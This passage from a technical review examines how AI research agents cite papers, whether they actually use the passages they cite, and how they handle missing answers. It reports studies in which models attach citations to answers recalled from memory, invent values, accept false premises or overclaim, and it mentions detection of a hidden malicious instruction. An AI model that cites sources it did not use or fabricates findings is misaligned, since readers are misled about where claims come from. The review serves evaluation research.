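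*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested systems that answer scientific questions and used the RAGAS toolkit to score citation faithfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.528. The same caution applies to these scores, because RAGAS rejected most of the supported claims in the SciFact test. The low scores could therefore include many citations that do support their claims.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are among the newest models named in these audits. The evidence for Opus 4.8 covers whether its citations exist and how accurately it extracts data, but not whether each citation supports its claim. Rates measured on older models may not hold for newer ones, which can do worse. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, 54.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were supported, compared with 76.8% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

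## Whether the cited passage was actually used

The audits above checked whether cited sources exist and support the claims, but not whether the agents took the claims from those sources. If the paper cited for claim A is well known, a model could write the loss values from memory and then cite lines 41–42 because they match.

Wallat and colleagues named this post-rationalization in 2024 and gave two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or draw on something else. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Later tests build on both.

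### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages. The team then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the questions again.

The model repeated its earlier statement in 63–70% of cases. When it did, it cited the planted passage 12% of the time if the team had chosen that passage at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The test covered one model and one set of questions, and did not measure how often the model would have cited those passages anyway.

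In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added that control and used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

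The model switched its citation to a planted passage it had not cited before for 9–15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and for 2.9% on a dataset of web text. These rates are below the earlier 57% partly because Khan and Bhuyan count every claim, whether or not the model repeated it. Counting the earlier results that way would lower the 57% to roughly 36–40%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the different models, prompts and planted words.

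The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. In 79–90% of these cases, the model cited the planted passage somewhere in its answer, but it had cited the same passage in every case before the planting. It cited the passage on the matching sentence in 11–20% of these cases.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on web text. The agents had to use fixed passages instead of searching, so they might behave differently in normal use.

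A planting test shows that a model can attach a citation by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in the original passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, that the model is arguably obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are now in the passage it cites.

### Removing passages

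A more direct test of claim A is to delete lines 41–42 and ask again. If the model no longer gives the loss values, its answer depended on those lines. If the answer stays the same, the values may have come from training, but they may also have come from the abstract or a table. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined this problem with 157 facts from long documents. Of these facts, 59 also appeared elsewhere in the document, nearly always on another page. The paper compares the model's answers when one copy is hidden and when all copies are hidden. If the answer stays the same with one copy hidden but changes with all of them hidden, it depended on the document.

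Removing one sentence at a time also takes many runs on a long paper. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the influence of every sentence from a smaller number of random removals:

1. Software splits the model's input into *d* sources, usually sentences.
2. It removes a random set of them and records the probability that the model gives to its original statement. It repeats this, for example, 32 times.
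3. It fits a formula that predicts this probability from which sources remain.
4. Each source's weight in the formula becomes its influence score.

Let *vᵢ* be 1 if source *i* stays and 0 if it goes, and let *f*(*v*) be the probability of the original statement. The formula is:

log[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*_d *v*_d

The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because a handful of sentences usually account for a statement.

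Random removal helps with repeated facts. Suppose the abstract repeats the value 2.27 from line 42. The model gives 2.27 a probability of 95% when its input includes at least one of the two sentences and 5% when it includes neither. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the probability, so a test that removes one sentence at a time would score both zero. Random removal sometimes deletes both, so the formula gives each a weight of about 2.9, before the push towards zero.

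In tests with two small models on three datasets, 32 removals were enough for ContextCite to match or beat simpler methods, such as choosing the sentences most similar in meaning to the statement. It also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the input as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But the main tests measure how well a method predicts the effect of removing text, which is what ContextCite is fitted to predict. They don't show whether ContextCite can distinguish an answer the model read in the text from one it recalled from training.

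### Altering a value

Altering the text forces a choice between the passage and any other source of the answer. For claim A, a tester could change 2.27 to 2.19 in line 42 and ask the same question again:

| Final loss in the new answer | What it shows |
|---|---|
| 2.19 | The model took this value from line 42 |
| 2.27, still citing lines 41–42 | The value came from training or from a copy that the tester missed, and the cited lines now contradict the claim |
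| 2.19, with a remark that it should be 2.27 | The model read line 42 but also had the original value from elsewhere |
| Another number, or none | Nothing certain about reliance |

The tester has to change every passage that reveals the original value. A sentence elsewhere saying that the loss fell by 0.04 would let the model calculate it, since 2.31 − 0.04 = 2.27. The result applies only to the value that was changed. The model could read the loss in line 42 and still recall the 2,000-step warm-up from its training data, so line 41 needs its own test.

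Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this kind of test on six models, with 800 questions each and passages from Wikipedia. Most of the altered values were dates. They counted a claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value after the change:

| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
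| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The two smallest models often gave no citations. The other four added citations to nearly all the claims they made from memory, although none of the passages still contained the original value.

The rates depend on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when a date was moved by 2–5 years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120–200 years. Rejecting a date that is more than a century off may be good judgement, so 2.19 is a better test value for line 42 than 21.9. About a quarter of the largest Qwen model's answers included an objection to the altered value, but Abbas and colleagues still counted them as based on the passage because the answers reported that value.

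The first version of the test overstated the problem because it changed the text of each passage but not the title, so a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Changing the titles too, and dropping cases where the question contained the value, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The results also show why removing every copy of a fact can't settle where an answer came from. A model may use the text even when it could answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims. A removal test would have pointed to memory in all of these cases, but when the model was given the altered passages, it followed them in 191.

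ContextCite did no better than guessing at identifying which claims the model had made from memory. Its AUC on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.51, where 0.50 is chance, although with only 35 such claims the true value could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.61.

An entailment model was also close to chance, with an AUC of 0.53. The entailment model's own weakness was at least part of the cause, because the altered passages contradicted the claims made from memory, and a careful check of the numbers should have caught those claims. Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks are bound to fail here because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary text, where a passage can support a claim that didn't come from it, but it doesn't explain the result with altered passages.

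The best signal in the study compares the model's confidence in a value with and without the passages. Its AUC averaged 0.79, but at every setting fewer than half of the claims it flagged came from memory. Altering values is therefore a practical way to measure a system's reliance on the passages across a sample, but readers can't yet reliably tell whether a single answer relied on them.

### What drives the decision to cite

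van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used activation patching, which copies the intermediate numbers (activations) that a component computes in one run into another run:

1. The model reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and answers a question about Uganda's capital.
2. It answers the same question with an irrelevant document.
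3. Software copies a component's activations from one run into the other.
4. The researchers measure whether the model now leans towards the opening bracket of a citation or towards a full stop.

The score for each copy is the share of the difference between the two runs that the copy restores. The score is 1 if copying from the relevant run makes the model lean towards a citation as strongly as it did in that run.

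Many components of the model contributed to the citation. Disrupting one of the attention heads, which pass information between words, removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring any single head usually brought back only 10–30%. The clearest cue was a name that appeared in both the document and the question. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result carries over to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question has the same words in both runs, copying the activations at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation.

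The activations at the answer itself were not among the strongest influences on whether the model cited the document, as they should have been if it cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a separate process, running alongside the answering, may determine whether the model cites. Consistent with this, a further test found that strengthening the identified components by 20% produced over 90% of the missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

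The evidence covers one small model, and the detailed analysis used short documents and questions built on a single template. The researchers didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they haven't shown directly that answering and citing are separate processes. The irrelevant documents were randomly chosen facts, presumably about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to identify the relevant document. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. On 6,808 questions that needed several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%, so the mechanism carries over to some extent. But a matching name is a poor guide in a scientific paper. For example, lines 41 and 44 both mention a warm-up, but only line 41 helps to support claim A.

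Asking a model where it got its answer is easier than examining its components. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer that question. A model stores data about the text it has processed. When the team removed or replaced the data for the document after the model had answered, the reported source never changed in the main test. When they replaced the data for the question and answer with data from a run that had used a different kind of document, the report always changed to match that run. So the models base the report on a trace left over from answering rather than on rereading the document. But that trace may record only that a supporting document was available, which is also true when a model answers from memory and cites the document afterwards. Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that such reports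 are generally accurate.

### Does reliance matter if the passage supports the claim?

Whether the model used the cited passage matters little for a single claim that someone checks carefully. The reader wants to know whether claim A is right, not how the model came to write it. If lines 41–42 support the claim, the reader can check it there. Researchers also remember results and look up the references later, and people don't generally call those references dishonest.

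Most readers don't check every claim, however, and a model that adds citations to answers from its training may also add them where there is no support. The models Abbas and colleagues tested did this when they cited passages that gave a different date. Readers then believe the answer came from the paper when it came from the model's training. A good support check would catch these citations, so they are a reason to check support as well as to measure reliance.

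Support checks can't catch a biased choice of sources. Suppose one paper finds that warm-up lowers the loss and another finds no effect. A model that learned in training that warm-up helps could say so and cite only the first paper. That paper would support the claim, but the reader would wrongly take the answer as a summary of both papers. A tester could reverse the finding in the model's copy of the first paper and see whether the model's conclusion changes.

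The risk is greater for results that the model already knows. In the test of Qwen2.5-7B, 13.2% of the claims that the model could produce without passages came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the others. An agent can't recall the results of a paper published after its model was trained, but it can still use what it remembers from earlier papers. A test of whether an agent uses the passages it cites should therefore include well-known papers, because testing only new ones could make the agent look more faithful than it is.

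## Recognising that a paper does not answer the question

An agent asked for the learning rate in lines 41–44 of the invented excerpt should report that those lines don't give it. To measure how often agents make up an answer instead, testers need questions that they know the text doesn't answer.

### Creating a missing answer

Most tests use one of three methods, shown here with questions about the excerpt:

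| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write a question that the text doesn't answer | "What was the loss at 7 billion parameters?" | The answer may be somewhere the writer overlooked |
| Remove the passage with the answer | Delete lines 41–42 and ask for the final loss | The model may remember the value or find another copy |
| Substitute an unrelated text | Supply a paper about seabirds and ask for the final loss | The mismatch is easy to notice |

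SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, includes questions that people altered so that the passage no longer answered them. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024) gives the example "Who moved to Hollywood in 2004?", paired with a passage about a move to Holyrood that year. In QASPER, experts wrote questions about computer science papers and marked those the paper doesn't answer. QASPER is closer to an agent's work because the paper is on the right subject and lacks only the answer.

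Models often judge claims correctly from memory, even without the evidence. For this reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which withholds the evidence for some claims, doesn't treat a definite verdict on them as a clear error. For an agent that has to cite a paper, a correct answer from memory is still an error when no passage in the paper supports it.

Some tests also count inconclusive evidence as a missing answer. The biomedical questions in PubMedQA are answered yes, no or maybe, and Wen and colleagues treat "maybe" as unanswerable. But a paper with mixed results still contains relevant evidence, so an agent would be wrong to report that it found none.

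### Measuring reports of absence

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer. Abstention precision is the share of its refusals where the text has no answer to the question.

Suppose an agent searches 100 papers for a tested warm-up setting, and 40 of them contain one:

| | Agent gives a setting | Agent reports "nothing here" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
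| Paper contains a setting | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Paper contains none | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The agent recognises 54 of the 60 empty papers, so its recall is 90%. It reports "nothing here" 60 times and is right 54 times, so its precision is also 90%. But it invents settings for the other six empty papers, which make up 15% of the settings it reports, and it misses six of the 40 real ones. These figures assume that it copies the other 34 correctly.

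If only 40 of 1,000 papers contain a setting and the same agent errs at the same rates, it finds 34 real settings and invents 96. Its reports of absence are now right 99.3% of the time (864 of 870), but 74% of the settings it reports are invented. Evaluations should therefore report the share of reported settings that are real, along with precision and recall for absence.

An agent can also abstain too often. If it reported "nothing here" for all of the first 100 papers, it would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 60%, but it would find nothing. Missed findings are harder to notice than invented ones. A reader who follows the citation for an invented setting will see that the paper doesn't give it, but has no reason to open a paper that the agent has reported as empty. A refusal is also weak evidence that there is no answer if the agent never looked, as happened when agents in Jeong's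 audit declined open questions without using their search tools.

Another pair of measures, coverage and selective risk, does not show how many finds a system loses. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) report both in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example with 100 papers, coverage is 40% and selective risk is 15%. The six lost finds lower coverage, but so do the 54 correct reports of absence. Abdaljalil and colleagues also set the penalty for abstaining to zero in their theory. A system that never answers then has the lowest possible penalty, so they need a separate requirement on coverage.

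### Removing and replacing the evidence

Wen and colleagues tested six models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, and told them to answer "Unanswerable" when they were not sure. The team supplied the original text, no text or text from an unrelated question. The table shows how often three of the models declined questions that the original text answers. It combines the published starting rates with the published changes:

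| Dataset | Text supplied | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER | Original | 13% | 15% | 41% |
| QASPER | None | 78% | 89% | 98% |
| QASPER | Unrelated | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| PubMedQA | Original | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| PubMedQA | None | 0% | 78% | 92% |
| PubMedQA | Unrelated | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| BioASQ | Original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BioASQ | None | 0% | 36% | 46% |
| BioASQ | Unrelated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

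BioASQ consists of yes-or-no questions from biomedical experts. When the text was unrelated to the question, none of the six models ever declined to answer. They tended to answer "no", and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 33.6%. Such an answer is a serious error in scientific work because it turns a lack of evidence into a negative finding. An agent that read the seabird paper and concluded that warm-up doesn't lower the loss would make the same mistake.

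GPT-4o, by contrast, declined too many questions on QASPER. It declined 98.6% of the unanswerable questions, but also 41% of the answerable ones, although it had the passages that answer them. Only about a tenth of the questions were unanswerable, so roughly four in five of its refusals were wrong. On SQuAD 2.0, where half of the questions are unanswerable, it declined 83.5% of the unanswerable questions and only 5.1% of the answerable ones, so about 94% of its refusals were correct. Results from general reading tests may therefore not hold for scientific papers.

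Even the 98.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unanswerable questions in this version of QASPER came with no text. GPT-4o only had to notice that the text was missing, rather than read a paper and establish that it didn't contain the answer.

Adding an unrelated passage to the supplied text raised Vicuna's overall QASPER score by 4.7 points. The unanswerable questions had no supplied text, so the added passage was the only text in the prompt, and its presence apparently made the model more likely to decline. Wen and colleagues also write that unrelated text led to many more refusals on answerable QASPER questions than no text did, but in their table this is true only of Vicuna.

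### Abstention after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, with 20 models and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. QASPER is one of these datasets, but others concern moral dilemmas or events after a model's training, so an average score over all of them is only loosely related to reading papers. The closest category is "underspecified context", where the question could be answered if the text gave one more detail. The team created such cases in mathematics and science by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems.

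Their broad definition of abstention includes any response that admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified responses using this definition and was right for 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models did not do better. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average. Precision was generally high, so the excessive refusals that Wen and colleagues saw on QASPER were not typical here.

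In the most discussed result, Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% worse on average after reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Abstention got worse even on mathematics and science, where the training improves accuracy. They compared two reasoning models with the models their developers had started from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. When a problem lacked a number it needed, the reasoning models often made one up.

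As s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its answers became more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of problems and got worse on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The models expressed uncertainty more often in their intermediate steps than in their final answers. In some cases, a model wrote that information was missing and still gave a definite answer. A developer could search the reasoning for such remarks, but precision fell when the team counted them as abstentions, especially for s1, whose training encourages it to question itself.

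A system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that described situations in which the model should not answer raised recall in both kinds of model, with no significant loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this solves the underlying problem, but such a prompt is easy to add to any literature agent.

### Results for models released in 2026

The newest models in these tests date from early 2025. Newer results exist, but few of them concern missing information in a paper.

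Anthropic tests its models for "input hallucinations". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes these as cases where the model claims to have tools that nobody gave it or invents content for missing inputs. For prompts that refer to missing content, Anthropic reported honest responses in 93.8% of cases for Mythos Preview and 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. A missing attachment is much easier to notice than a missing value in a long paper, so models probably make errors at least 6–8% of the time when a paper lacks the value they need. Anthropic also describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but hallucination covers much more than missing information.

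The study by Abdaljalil and colleagues deals directly with scientific claims and includes GPT-5.2. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model splits a claim into conditions and marks the critical ones.
2. An entailment model compares each condition with each sentence of evidence and keeps the highest scores for support and for contradiction.
3. The system calls the claim refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and supported if it supports all of them. Otherwise the verdict is "not enough information".
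4. The system abstains if its confidence is too low. Confidence is the largest gap between the two scores for any critical condition.

On claims from SciFact, accuracy was between 39.5% and 40.5% whichever language model wrote the conditions. Two altered versions of the system help explain this figure. One skipped the comparison with the evidence, so it always answered "not enough information", and it was 100% accurate. The other had to give a definite verdict every time and was 0% accurate. Every claim in the sample must therefore have been labelled "not enough information".

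If those labels are right, the full system found support or contradiction in about 60% of the cases that had neither. But SciFact as a whole also contains supported and refuted claims, so an error in loading the labels could have produced the same figures. Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute the perfect score to a default answer that matches either the most common label or an empty one, but they don't determine which.

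The study also doesn't measure whether GPT-5.2 can recognise when to abstain, because the entailment model made the judgements. It does show that the system's confidence score can be a poor guide. On PubMedQA, abstaining on the least certain 20% of questions raised the error rate among the rest for all six language models, when it should have lowered it. The rate rose from 51.5% to 56.0% with GPT-4o-mini and from 65.0% to 65.6% with GPT-5.2. On SciFact, it fell from about 60% to about 51%.

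A more direct test lets the model decline to answer. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) adds the answer "unknown" to the usual "true" and "false" for 3,996 medical hypotheses. It compares models that rely on memory with models that receive structured evidence, and examines whether they choose "unknown" mainly in difficult cases. The same option would suit a test on full papers that includes both questions the paper answers and questions it doesn't.

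### Missing items in data extraction

Researchers who write systematic reviews often face this problem. They look for the same items in every study, such as the number of participants or the dose, and some studies don't report them.

Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, asked 11 questions about each of 33 papers, which gave 363 pairs of a paper and a question. Human readers found no answer for 26% of the pairs. The team compared these readings with GPT-4-Turbo, run once or three times with the results combined, and with Elicit, a commercial tool for extracting data from papers. All of the runs date from January 2024. The last two rows of the table follow approximately from the published rates:

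| | GPT-4-Turbo, one run | GPT-4-Turbo, three runs | Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered where people found nothing (share of all pairs) | 15% | 19% | 27% |
| Found nothing where people had an answer (share of all pairs) | 21% | 15% | Almost 0% |
| Abstention recall | About 40% | About 27% | Almost 0% |
| Abstention precision | About 33% | About 32% | Only one report of absence |

When GPT-4-Turbo reported no data, the human readers agreed only about a third of the time. If it had reported no data at random, they would have agreed 26% of the time. Combining three runs recovered some answers that a single run missed, but it also added wrong ones, because each run is another chance to find something that looks relevant.

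Elicit reported a missing answer for only one pair, yet human evaluators rated its answers the best of the three. Ratings of answer quality can therefore be high even when a system usually fails to report missing answers.

Most of the wrong answers relied on real text. Spillias and colleagues searched the papers for the passages the tools had returned and found all but one. In one case, the question was how a community monitors its fishery, and the human reader had found no answer. The tools described fishers observing changes in seagrass meadows, which the team judged a convincing misreading of the question. A program that checks only whether the quotation is genuine would pass such an answer.

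The human readings were sometimes wrong too. The team re-examined 56 pairs that evaluators had flagged, often because the human and machine answers differed sharply. In 28, the tool's answer was appropriate, and sometimes the person had missed a detail. In seven, the tool had clearly misread the question, and in 21 its answer was true but too general. Some answers counted as false finds may therefore be correct, in which case the tools' true abstention precision and recall would differ from those in the table.

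The readers began with 93 papers and excluded 60 because they were off topic or couldn't answer the questions. An agent working through search results would find many papers like those, but the tools haven't been tested on them.

Spillias and colleagues consider lost answers more harmful than false finds, because reviewers can filter out false finds. That is reasonable for 33 papers. When the item is rare and the collection is large, as in the example with 1,000 papers, the filtering may take longer than the original search would have.

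Free chatbots did worse in a pilot test by Forero and Nieminen (2026), in *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok to identify the statistical software used in five biomedical articles. Two of these were narrative reviews, which summarise other research in prose and had used no such software:

| Article | Software used | ChatGPT | Gemini | DeepSeek | Grok |
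|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative review | None | R 3.3.0, SAS 9.3 | SPSS 25.0 | R | R, SPSS |
| Narrative review | None | SAS 9.4, R 4.1.2 | SPSS 29.0 | None | None |
| Meta-analysis | OpenMeta[Analyst] | SPSS, R, Python, Stata, SAS | SPSS 25.0 | SPSS | SPSS |
| Clinical trial | SAS 9.4 | SPSS, SAS, Stata | SPSS 26.0 | R | None |
| Animal study | GraphPad Prism 8.0 | SPSS, SAS, Stata | GraphPad Prism 8.0 | Stata | None |

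Six of the eight answers about the narrative reviews named a program, some with a version number. Grok also reported no software for two articles that had used some. However, the chatbots received only the articles' identification numbers and may never have opened the text. The test therefore shows that they answered anyway, but not how they would perform with the full article.

For the main study, Forero and Nieminen used an ordinary program that searches the full text for a list of software names, and checked its results by hand. The program found no software in 8.9% of 1,740 articles. Searching for known names is a good way to check an agent's report that a paper doesn't mention something, provided the list is complete.

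*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of error across the research on clinical studies. It covers 117 publications up to August 2024, 17 of which used large language models. Several of these describe models that invented plausible content when information was missing or only implied, and one model made up numbers of participants. The review gives no overall rate for such errors.

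Only 30 of the 117 publications used full texts, and the others used titles and abstracts. A value missing from the abstract is often in the paper, so a test based on abstracts can mark a report of absence as correct even though the full paper gives the value.

### Why models answer without evidence

**Scoring that rewards guessing.** *Twin Worlds* (2026), citing Kalai and colleagues, argues that developers train models mainly to do well on benchmarks and not to recognise their own limits. The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*c* for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from a guess, so guessing pays if:

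*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

Many benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers, so the penalty *c* is 0 and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. If every question in the test has an answer, the penalty has little effect on reports that a paper lacks the answer, because such a report never earns a point.

The best evidence that rewarding correct answers discourages abstention comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention got worse in the last stage, which rewards answers that software can verify as correct. But on questions with missing context, the sharpest drop came in the first stage, when the model learns to imitate example answers. Rewards for correct answers can't explain this drop. The researchers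 suspect that the examples include too few such questions, so changing the scoring may not be enough without better examples.

**Prompts that presuppose an answer.** The question "What learning rate did the team use?" implies that the paper gives one, and "What statistical software did the authors use?" implies that they used some. Even recent models sometimes accept false assumptions. In Anthropic's test of false premises, Mythos Preview responded honestly in 80.0% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 76.0%. Anthropic also reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that tell it to assert things it knows to be false. This is only indirect evidence, because such an instruction puts far more pressure on a model than an ordinary question does.

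A better system prompt improved results in AbstentionBench, which shows that wording matters. Wording seems to have affected the BioASQ results too, because Wen and colleagues told the models to answer yes-or-no questions with only "Yes" or "No" before mentioning "Unanswerable". Yet PubMedQA also has yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o declined to answer every answerable one when the text was unrelated.

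Allowing a model to decline is not enough either. Spillias and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to indicate when it found nothing relevant, but in a single run it still answered nearly 60% of the questions for which people had found no answer.

A model trained on many clinical trials may fill in details that trials normally report, even when the paper it is given doesn't contain them. Schmidt and colleagues describe models that were trained further on randomised trials and then invented trial details when given other kinds of study. This is good evidence for the explanation because the invented details matched the additional training.

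The chatbots' answers about software also fit this pattern. SPSS was the most common program in the 1,740 articles, at 37.1%, and Gemini named it for four of the five articles in the pilot. Gemini's only correct answer was GraphPad Prism, for the animal study. Prism is also the most common program in laboratory research on animals and cells. Gemini may have read that article, since it gave the right version number, or it may have guessed correctly.

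A controlled test could separate these possibilities. Testers could delete every mention of software from the full text of several kinds of study, then ask a model which program each study used. If the model named SPSS for patient surveys and Prism for animal studies, it would be guessing from the type of study, but if it named the program each study had used, it would be remembering the article. Repeating the test with the question "Does this article name any statistical software?" would show how much of the error comes from the wording of the original question.

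## Reporting that a paper contains nothing usable

An agent that notices a missing value still has to report the gap so that a reader can check it and act on it. Whether a missing value is a gap depends on what the reader wants to do.

The invented excerpt has a usable setting for a 125-million-parameter model, only an untested suggestion for a 7-billion-parameter one, and nothing for a chemist looking for a reaction temperature. An agent therefore can't label a paper "actionable" once and reuse the label for later requests. Before reading, it needs to know the task and any details that determine whether a result applies, such as model size.

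### Five reasons for finding nothing

"Nothing found" can describe five different situations, and each calls for a different next step:

| State | Example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Text not obtained or not parsed | The value appears only in a figure, and the parser kept only the text | Find another copy or look at the figure |
| Part unread | The agent stopped before the appendix | Read the rest |
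| Topic absent | A chemist's agent opens the warm-up paper | Drop the paper |
| Topic present, details missing | The paper describes the warm-up but never gives the learning rate | Check the published code or ask the authors |
| Details present, not applicable | The authors tried the setting only on a small model | Test it first or look for another paper |

If an agent hasn't parsed the text or has read only part of it, it doesn't yet know what the paper contains. Reporting that the topic is absent would lead the reader to drop a paper that may contain the answer.

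*HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on cold spray, a process that coats surfaces with metal powder, includes a case where a paper gave its values only in a figure. The paper had tested how nickel content affects hardness in four samples. The language model couldn't read the figure, but the system detected that values were probably missing. With a different threshold, it would have sent the paper to a person.

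*Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) also distinguishes failed extraction from missing information. Its system extracts data from the abstracts of case reports on sarcoma, a type of cancer. Software checks each answer and returns rejected ones to the model, for up to three attempts. If none passes, the system omits the item from the record and logs the last error. If the abstract doesn't mention the item, the record contains "unknown" or an empty list. The system doesn't read the full paper, so an item marked "unknown" may still appear there.

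Sometimes an agent has to try a method to find out that it doesn't apply. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, had a coding agent look for ways to speed up llama.cpp, a program that runs language models. The agent found a paper that proposed merging several steps of the calculation into one. It tried to implement this, but llama.cpp held the model's parameters in a compressed format that the necessary function didn't support. Using the method would have required changing how the program loads models.

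### What can stand in for a line reference

When an agent reports that a paper lacks something, it usually has no line to cite. Line 43 is an exception, because the authors report there that they did not test larger models.

In other cases, the agent can supply a record of its search:

- the version of the paper and the sections it read, including any supplement
- the search terms it tried
- the nearest passages, with line numbers and the reason each falls short

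The search terms for the learning rate should include "LR" and "step size", since authors use different names for it. The nearest passage, line 41, mentions the warm-up but gives no learning rate, which a reader can check in seconds. The search record doesn't prove that the value is absent, but it lets the reader repeat or extend the search.

An agent can only record what its tools return. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. Its search tool read at most the first million characters of each text, but when it found nothing, it printed "Searched the FULL text". In one transcript, the search term began 72 characters after the limit.

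Jeffries gave three models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the results of such searches either in the original wording or in a new wording that stated the limit. Every answer made a claim that the search couldn't support under the original wording, compared with 8% under the new wording. Verifiers who saw only the tool's output accepted the false answers in all 30 of their verdicts under the original wording and in none under the new wording. Some of the new messages also included instructions on how to treat the limit, so stating it may not account for the whole effect.

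Few scientific papers are a million characters long, but a cap on the number of results can mislead an agent in the same way. Another tool in the archive printed "Found 20 document(s)" for a year with 4,772 matches.

A second model can't correct this if it has only the agent's tool output. In a further test with 46 false answers, verifiers rejected all of them only when they were given the missing facts and asked whether the answer was correct. Verifiers with only the tool output accepted at least 96% of the false answers, whichever question they were asked.

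### Testing a report of absence

One test is to plant a usable item in a copy of the paper and see whether the agent finds it. A tester could add a sentence to the appendix giving the result of a 2,000-step warm-up for a 7-billion-parameter model, then ask the agent to find training settings for that size in each version. The agent should report nothing usable in the original and cite the added sentence in the altered copy. If it reports nothing usable in either, its correct report on the original is weak evidence that it read the paper.

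The planted item needs to be checked before the main test. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in sets of files. They first confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. For a paper, this would mean first showing the model the planted sentence alone. If the model doesn't recognise the sentence as usable then, missing it in the full paper isn't evidence of how thoroughly the model reads.

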